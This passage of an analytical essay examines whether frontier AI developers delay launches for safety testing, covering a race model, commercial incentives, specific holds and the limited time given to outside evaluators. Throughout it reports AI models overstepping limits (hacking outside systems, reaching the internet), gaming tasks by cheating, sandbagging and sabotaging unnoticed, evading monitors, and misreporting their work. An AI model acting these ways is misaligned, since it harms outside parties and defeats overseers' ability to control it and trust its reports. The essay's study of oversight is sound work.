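Anthropic's position resembles that of a developer that will test if others do. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company regardless of what other developers do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

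### A race in which everyone fears the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show that developers may not be careful even if they would suffer the full consequences of a disaster.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

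Start with the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

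*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or total safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With *μ* = 2 and full enmity, two teams choose total safety and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If losing bothers the five teams only half as much (*e* = 0.5), the chance falls to 20%. More competitors or more hostility makes the race more dangerous, at least when capabilities are unknown.

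In the paper's model, more information can, surprisingly, make disaster more likely. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability. It rises to 33% when each team knows its own capability and to about 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Public rankings like Epoch's provide this sort of information, although they also help customers and regulators, who aren't in the model.

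In the worked example, the developer took too much risk because others bore most of the harm. In the model, every team loses everything in a disaster but still takes risks, because losing the race is also bad. A law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would correct the first problem but might not fully correct the second.

In the model, however, every precaution slows a team down and the race ends when somebody wins. Frontier AI development hasn't worked like that so far. Seventeen AI models took the lead in just over two years, and a developer that lost one round could win the next. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race. Developers still have a reason to hurry, but each loss should matter much less, so *e* should be well below 1.

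That could change if developers believe a decisive lead is close. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A developer with that belief may see a twelve-week delay as a threat to its survival, even if the delay costs only $750 million in sales.

### Can testing pay for itself?

Releasing a faulty model is also expensive. If a developer doesn't find a fault before launch, it will often have to repair it later, when customers already depend on the model. Anthropic told investors that it might discover abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If the developer would have found the fault eventually, the delay from testing includes only the time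 spent testing, not the time spent on repair.

Liability is another reason to test. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned it could be sued over harm caused by its models. Careful outside testing might prevent such harm, and a record of the testing might help a developer in court. CBS News expects the market to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price after an incident would cost shareholders $10 billion, as much as the entire harm in the worked example. So if investors react strongly, the developer's share of the harm could be well above a tenth, or even above 100%.

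Anthropic's warnings are weak evidence of how large these costs are. A prospectus lists nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from investor lawsuits, and gives no probabilities. The filing does show that the company regards both unsafe releases and falling behind as financial risks, but the published extracts don't indicate which it considers larger.

The evidence that customers quickly leave a developer over safety is mixed at best. After OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies, Anthropic still struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had security incidents of its own and OpenAI might have grown even faster without the hacking.

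A reputation for caution can lose a developer customers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not about testing, and some customers may have liked the company better for refusing.

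There is also a limit to what even perfectly informed customers would pay for. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. Drivers will pay for good brakes to protect themselves, and this protects pedestrians too. Some faults in AI models are similar. A company that lets a model work on its software has good reason to pay for tests of whether the model deletes files or leaks passwords.

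A model that helps a stranger build a biological weapon still works as well as ever for its other customers. A bank that buys a chatbot gains almost nothing from knowing that the model refuses 90% of dangerous biology prompts instead of 66%. The bank is no more likely than anyone else to be a victim, and choosing a safer product wouldn't protect it while others used the dangerous one. The commercial case for testing is therefore weaker for the catastrophic risks that evaluators look for in frontier models than for everyday reliability and security.

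Independent tests could strengthen that case a little. Customers can't inspect a model themselves, so without outside results a careful developer may look no safer than a careless one. Published scores would let customers who care about safety choose accordingly, and would give insurers a basis for their prices. The results would have to be public when customers choose, and the tests similar enough to compare. A developer may still learn of a fault from a confidential audit, but can't win many customers with it.

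## What have developers done when testing conflicted with a launch?

Developers have shortened tests to keep launch dates, but they have also postponed, restricted or cancelled launches because of test results. Most publicly known cases of a developer holding back a launch date from 2026, and in most of them the developer had already found a danger. In the clearest case of a developer waiting only to finish its tests, OpenAI delayed a model it planned to give away.

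### Tests cut short

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers of its o3 model had only days. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in the tests complained that testing was less thorough and had too few resources. They said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the approach "reckless" and thought that more powerful models called for more caution.

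OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is fair for tests that a computer can run overnight, but weaker for manual red teaming or capability elicitation, where each round depends on the one before.

OpenAI had committed to testing whether models become more dangerous when someone trains them further on specialised data, for example in biology. The same Financial Times report found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI said that no standard requires this kind of test and that it documents what it does. This complaint is more serious than the one about the number of days spent on testing, because automation can speed up tests but can't make up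 for leaving one out.

The contrast between six months and a few days may overstate the change. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of o3 had worked with early checkpoints before they got the final candidates. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final model. If OpenAI is right, the useful testing time was longer than the reported few days.

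GPT-4o is an older case with a more direct conflict over a launch date. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The tests didn't stop the launch, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept to the date after a bad result, but planning the party in advance would have made such a result more awkward to act on.

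Other developers released models before publishing a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. It said that the first version was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. A late report is weaker evidence of haste than a short testing period, because the developer may have done the tests on time. But it does show that these developers weren't willing to delay a launch until outsiders could read the results.

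### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals

OpenAI also published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI said the other developer's system would already have raised the danger, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

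The clause covers safeguards rather than tests, but it could still shorten a delay, because a developer that can launch with weaker safeguards has less to fix and retest first. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment constrains its use of the clause, since an announcement would invite criticism. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped training models while competitors continued.

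Both companies reason like a developer that tests only if it expects its rival to test, as in the earlier table of invented profits. Their policies now allow exceptions when a rival is less careful or close behind, which is when a delay hurts them most. A defender could say that these exceptions are more honest than a pledge the company would break under pressure, which only gives false comfort. But safety staff can point to a written pledge when managers want to launch, and they lose some influence if it has an exception for competition.

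OpenAI has since tightened its rules in other respects. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it needed to go beyond its current framework, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It had not previously monitored all the training and internal use in which models had access to tools. It now required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were trained or evaluated with access to tools.

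Under one of the new rules, if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause may last only hours and affects training or internal work, not a launch, so it is much less disruptive than postponing a product.

### Holds before the summer of 2026

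In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model a few days before its planned release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late. It had not announced any dangerous finding, so this is the best example of a developer accepting a delay just to do more testing.

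A developer might be much less willing to delay a paid model that it runs on its own computers and can withdraw or repair than OpenAI was to delay gpt-oss. OpenAI was giving gpt-oss away, so it lost few sales by waiting. And as Altman pointed out, a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so testing them first is more valuable. OpenAI had also postponed gpt-oss once before, in June, because of an unexpected research result, so the tests may not have been the only reason it was late.

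In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations after its own tests showed that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The organisations were meant to use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic set no date for a general release and instead launched two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about two months later. The company was therefore willing to forgo broad sales of its best model for a while, though it could still charge the selected organisations and gained a good deal of attention.

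The US government then applied export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the new models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. Bove calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

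Anthropic didn't choose this hold, so it isn't evidence of the company's preferences, but it does give a rough idea of how well a developer can withstand a delay. The suspension took up most of the last three weeks of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. Customers could still use older Claude models, and revenue might have risen even more without the suspension, but 19 days without its newest models clearly did not cripple the company.

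In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. We don't know what Meta found or how long it waited, so we can't tell whether it was fixing a problem, holding the model back over an unresolved risk or postponing the launch for ordinary reasons. Zuckerberg also had a reason to present the delay as responsible conduct, because he cited it while implying that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown.

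### GPT-6 Astra: a hold that turned into a restriction

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, it also paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. The company had already stopped some training after its agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As part of that, it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

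OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no sum, but it estimated that monitoring alone requires about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Spending this much is more than a gesture, but much of it protects OpenAI's own systems, and another break-in could expose the company to lawsuits or regulation. The spending may therefore have been worthwhile even to managers who cared little about the public.

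In August, OpenAI's evaluators found that Astra's abilities were as dangerous as they had feared. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included some of those flaws, the evaluators built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of its attacks used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

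A risk that testers could not rule out on 7 August turned out to be real within 25 days. This favours holding a release while a risk is unresolved, but it is only one case, and a company is more likely to publicise a suspicion that proved right than one that needlessly delayed a release by a month.

OpenAI used the same weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that came with a jailbreak, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

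OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had not announced a launch date, so the length of the delay is unclear. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, but most of OpenAI's customers had a much shorter wait than Anthropic's.

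OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws. It also warned ordinary users that extra checks might interrupt harmless tasks, even some unrelated to security. Restricting the model allowed OpenAI to launch sooner, but users got a somewhat less useful product.

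OpenAI did not delay Astra for every worrying result. The company relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to notice dangerous behaviour. On launch day, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was harder with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

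The company disclosed the finding of increased danger but did not delay the release. It said that it had seen these problems mainly when it instructed the model to hide something, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in other tests. It also added monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". Critics could reply that monitoring is a poor remedy for a model that has become better at evading it.

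### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, 25 days after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

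Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. These faults matter most in the product OpenAI was building, because a user who lets an AI model work alone for hours has to know whether it did something it wasn't supposed to do.

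The academics interviewed for Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained its criteria. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He would slow deployment while such risks remain but continue the research. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

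OpenAI kept releasing other models. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the sibling model GPT-6.1 Terra. The report includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, which are similar to the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Cancelling one model was therefore less of a setback for OpenAI than halting all releases would have been.

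The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship than they would have with an October launch. OpenAI went almost eleven weeks between its two Astra releases, while the typical leader of Epoch AI's index stays on top for about seven. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, it was about level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the index, although Anthropic had previously trailed OpenAI. The hold may have helped Anthropic catch up, but Anthropic might well have done so anyway.

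Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem in the extra weeks, reduced it enough to pass or accepted more of it than in September. According to the safety report for the new models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they are "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section called "Blocker Deception". The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model, so GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than GPT-6.1 was.

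According to the same safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Before release, OpenAI noticed that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak and adjusted what the models refuse. Thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but expects the monitoring to lose its value soon.

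Accounts differ on how much OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on hacking. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that OpenAI began selling to the public capabilities it had limited to approved security teams two weeks earlier. But the safety report says OpenAI planned to give the version with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. Both can be partly true, because anyone can buy the model, but an ordinary customer would have to get past its refusals to use its full hacking abilities. How much OpenAI relaxed its restrictions therefore depends on how hard those refusals are to bypass.

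### When OpenAI stopped training

In late September, OpenAI paused training for the second time, after an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but earlier reports give 20 September. The pause probably lasted about a week, since OpenAI disclosed it in the last full week of September and resumed training on 1 October.

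During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, and it fixed them before resuming training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But OpenAI alone decided when the work was good enough, and it did not announce the restart until three weeks later, on 23 October.

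A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

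Pauses in training address a danger that tests before a launch can miss. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in which the company had deliberately left safeguards off. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems, also during tests and without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports an argument by Alan Chan of GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) that the evaluations developers publish may not reflect how they use their models internally. A later launch date would not have prevented either set of break-ins, and it could have increased the risk if staff had used the model with its safeguards off during the extra weeks.

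These pauses also do little to disrupt a developer's business, because a company that stops training for a week can keep selling its existing models, and customers will notice only if the next release is late. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after it resumed training, but it hasn't said whether the pause delayed the release.

### Would a developer wait without a bad result?

The table arranges the cases by the kind of delay.

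| Kind of delay | Case | What the developer found | How long it lasted | What customers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing window cut short | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nothing that stopped the launch | No known delay | The model, on the planned date |
| Testing window cut short | o3, April 2025 | Nothing that stopped the launch | No known delay | The model |
| Extra testing | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | No fault announced | About 3 weeks | The model, free to download |
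| Restricted release | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking abilities | No general release | Newer models about 2 months later |
| Hold over an unresolved risk, then restriction | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking abilities, first suspected and then confirmed | "Several weeks" for parts of the work | A staged release with limited hacking functions |
| Cancellation | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding its task and misreporting its work | 50 days until the replacement | GPT-6.2 Astra |
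| Repair during training | OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | A model had reached the internet | About a week | No launch directly affected |
| Unclear | A Meta Muse model, 2026 | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown |
| Government order after launch | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not the developer's decision | 19 days | Anthropic's older models |

The table includes only disclosed cases, so it can't show how often developers wait. The two rushed tests became known because people involved talked to newspapers, while developers announced most of the holds themselves. We hear about rushed tests when insiders are unhappy enough to leak them, and about delays when a company wants credit for them or can't hide them. A developer may have quietly moved an unannounced launch by a month, or cut a test short without anyone complaining. OpenAI appears often partly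 because it publishes more about its decisions than some rivals and gets more press coverage, so the table is a poor basis for ranking companies by caution.

Several of the holds also came after public embarrassments. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed incidents in which its models had accessed systems they shouldn't have, and it named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down in August. By the time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have looked terrible. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have made the same decisions without those incidents. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before that summer's incidents, which is some evidence that developers hold models back without such pressure, at least when the danger is clear.

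These holds are also weak evidence of support for testing, because the developers were reacting to known faults rather than waiting to find out whether there were any. In the earlier worked example, a developer that would bear a tenth of the harm from a fault gained from a four-week delay only if the chance of finding and fixing the fault was above 25%. Once OpenAI knew that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, the chance that it had a fault was close to 100%, so even a rather selfish company might have held the model back. It is hard to infer from this case what OpenAI would do if evaluators wanted four more weeks and had a 3% chance of finding something.

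The open-weight model comes closest to that situation, because OpenAI waited without having announced a fault, but the model was free. GPT-4o and o3 were commercial products, and OpenAI apparently shortened their tests. This thin evidence suggests that developers stop for serious findings, sometimes at considerable expense, but are less willing to give testers time to look for them. That would explain how a developer can sincerely support testing and still keep it short.

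A developer could provide better evidence by publishing four dates for every model: the planned launch, the testers' first access, the final test results and the actual release. If launches regularly moved when tests overran, even though the tests found nothing, that would show the developer was willing to wait. Some of these dates are already public. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had 18 days for its tests, far more than testers of o3 reportedly had. But without the planned launch date, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company delayed the launch for the tests or made the tests fit its launch schedule.

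## How much time do outside evaluators get, and what do their findings change?

Outside evaluators who described their tests of frontier models in 2025 and 2026 mostly had one to three weeks before release, and in one case only four working days. The public can rarely trace a change in a model to their findings. Most known holds on releases began with a developer's own tests, so there is little evidence that outside findings change launch dates.

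### More access since 2024, but not much more time

In 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but had apparently had no special access since, though many people assumed it regularly tested unreleased models. The blog found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model for tests of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had apparently shared models with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only versions with safety training.

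Developers did invite outside red teamers at the time. The blog argued that this was a poor substitute, because an invited expert might spend about 10 hours on a model, while an evaluation team brings tests it has spent about 10,000 hours developing.

Outside testing has since become much more common. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. Reports also appear sooner. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after the model's release, but it published its 2026 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the day each model launched.

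Evaluators also see more than they used to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. But access still varies between developers. In one round of tests, the UK institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

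It is less clear that evaluators now get more time. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, and had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days in September 2026 (METR, 2026). According to NPR, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its tests, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

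| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with the model | Version tested | When the report appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week before release | Early checkpoint | Release day |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days until the draft report | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Release day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Day of the limited launch |
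| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | Pre-release version | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Pre-release version | Release day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days, about 15 of them business days | Pre-release version | Sent to OpenAI four days before release |

None of METR's reports in the table reached the public before release day, so nobody outside could use them to argue for a delay.

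SecureBio got four days with Astra, which is surprising because OpenAI had held the model back for weeks. The hold was about hacking, whereas SecureBio tests biology, which may explain the short access. OpenAI may also have finished the version worth testing only near the end. Still, the case shows that outside evaluators don't automatically get more time when a developer holds a model back. SecureBio got nearly four times as many business days for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

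### What can an evaluator settle in a few days?

Evaluators can have less usable time than the length of a testing window suggests. METR published a dated account of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as the final version on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, so it had only two days to repeat the main tests.

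Those two days were probably enough for METR's question. It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. To check whether this was far too low, METR counted successful cheating as success and left out seven faulty tasks, which raised the estimate to about 5 hours and 15 minutes. Even after six more months of progress, it expected a figure below 20 hours, which it thought was too low for the kinds of catastrophe it was considering. The measurement could have been off by a factor of two without changing the conclusion.

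METR's conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the results. METR did not independently verify these statements.

GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, was much harder to assess. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

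A two-week extension might have produced a better estimate, but METR's existing tasks still wouldn't have been a reliable test for such a capable model. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI gave the model to its first "trusted partners" on the day METR published. METR had not called for a delay, so OpenAI was not overruling its evaluator.

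These two tests suggest that a short window works best for models far below a dangerous threshold. When a model is closer to the threshold, evaluators have to decide which conflicting results to believe, and a delay might be more useful. Without a delay, they can at least state how limited their work was. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR says it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple tools and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

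### How often does a finding lead to a visible change?

The broadest evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Four researchers extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They kept 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

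For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A qualifying response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, but the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

For example, suppose evaluators report that a model gives dangerous answers when users write in a rare language. If the developer adds a filter and credits the evaluators' report, that counts as a response. If the developer adds the filter without explanation, or ignores the finding completely, the finding is included in the 86%.

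The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond in this way, if the researchers found every public response. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems without a public response, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many quiet fixes there were. OpenAI credits British and American government testers with improvements to its systems, but a general acknowledgement doesn't meet the study's definition of a response, which requires linking a particular fix to a particular finding.

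The study provides even less evidence about delays. The researchers' examples of a response do not include a postponed launch, and if a developer delayed a release to fix a fault, they would presumably record it as a fix. Many of the findings probably concerned models that were already on sale, so they came too late to delay a release. But evaluators may have privately warned developers before launch about faults that were never made public. If so, a count of public findings would miss some of the cases in which outside testing worked best.

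The researchers cautiously conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can trace and verify. That seems right, and it is a serious criticism even if developers have quietly fixed many faults, because evaluators can't check a repair they don't know about. Governments did not do much better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

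Outside evaluators sometimes criticize a developer's reasoning rather than its model. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk in this area from Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR published the review in May, about three months after the model's release, so the criticism could improve the next risk report but not delay that launch. In an earlier review, also published after the release, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model but disputed several of the claims behind it.

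An evaluation can also be useful without changing anything. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that outside testing produced findings "consistent with" the company's own view that the model was far from replacing its researchers. If the model was safe in this respect, there was nothing to fix. The fair measure would be how often developers respond when evaluators find a problem, and how often they wait when evaluators need more time to look for one. The Belfer study measures the responses that are public, but the only evidence on waiting comes from individual cases.

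### Why evaluators have little power over a launch date

The developer decides when an evaluator gets the model and when customers do. Evaluators who want more time can ask for it, narrow their tests or refuse to take part. If they refuse, they lose access to the most advanced models, but the developer can usually launch anyway because no law requires the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an evaluator, expects the lack of time to get worse.

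Evaluators have some influence, because a developer benefits from being able to say that outsiders tested its model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, near the top of the launch announcement. Anthropic might have been embarrassed if METR had complained publicly or had refused to take part because it had too little time. But this influence depends on customers and journalists noticing. METR called its test preliminary and said it had neither verified compliance with any specific threshold nor assessed whether the model had particular alignment properties, but a customer who read only the announcement wouldn't know that.

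The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A hurried test could do this if a developer presents it as a full test. Evaluators can reduce the danger by publishing how many days they had for testing, as SecureBio and METR have done.

Developers may also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol under an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information, and METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved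 the final text.

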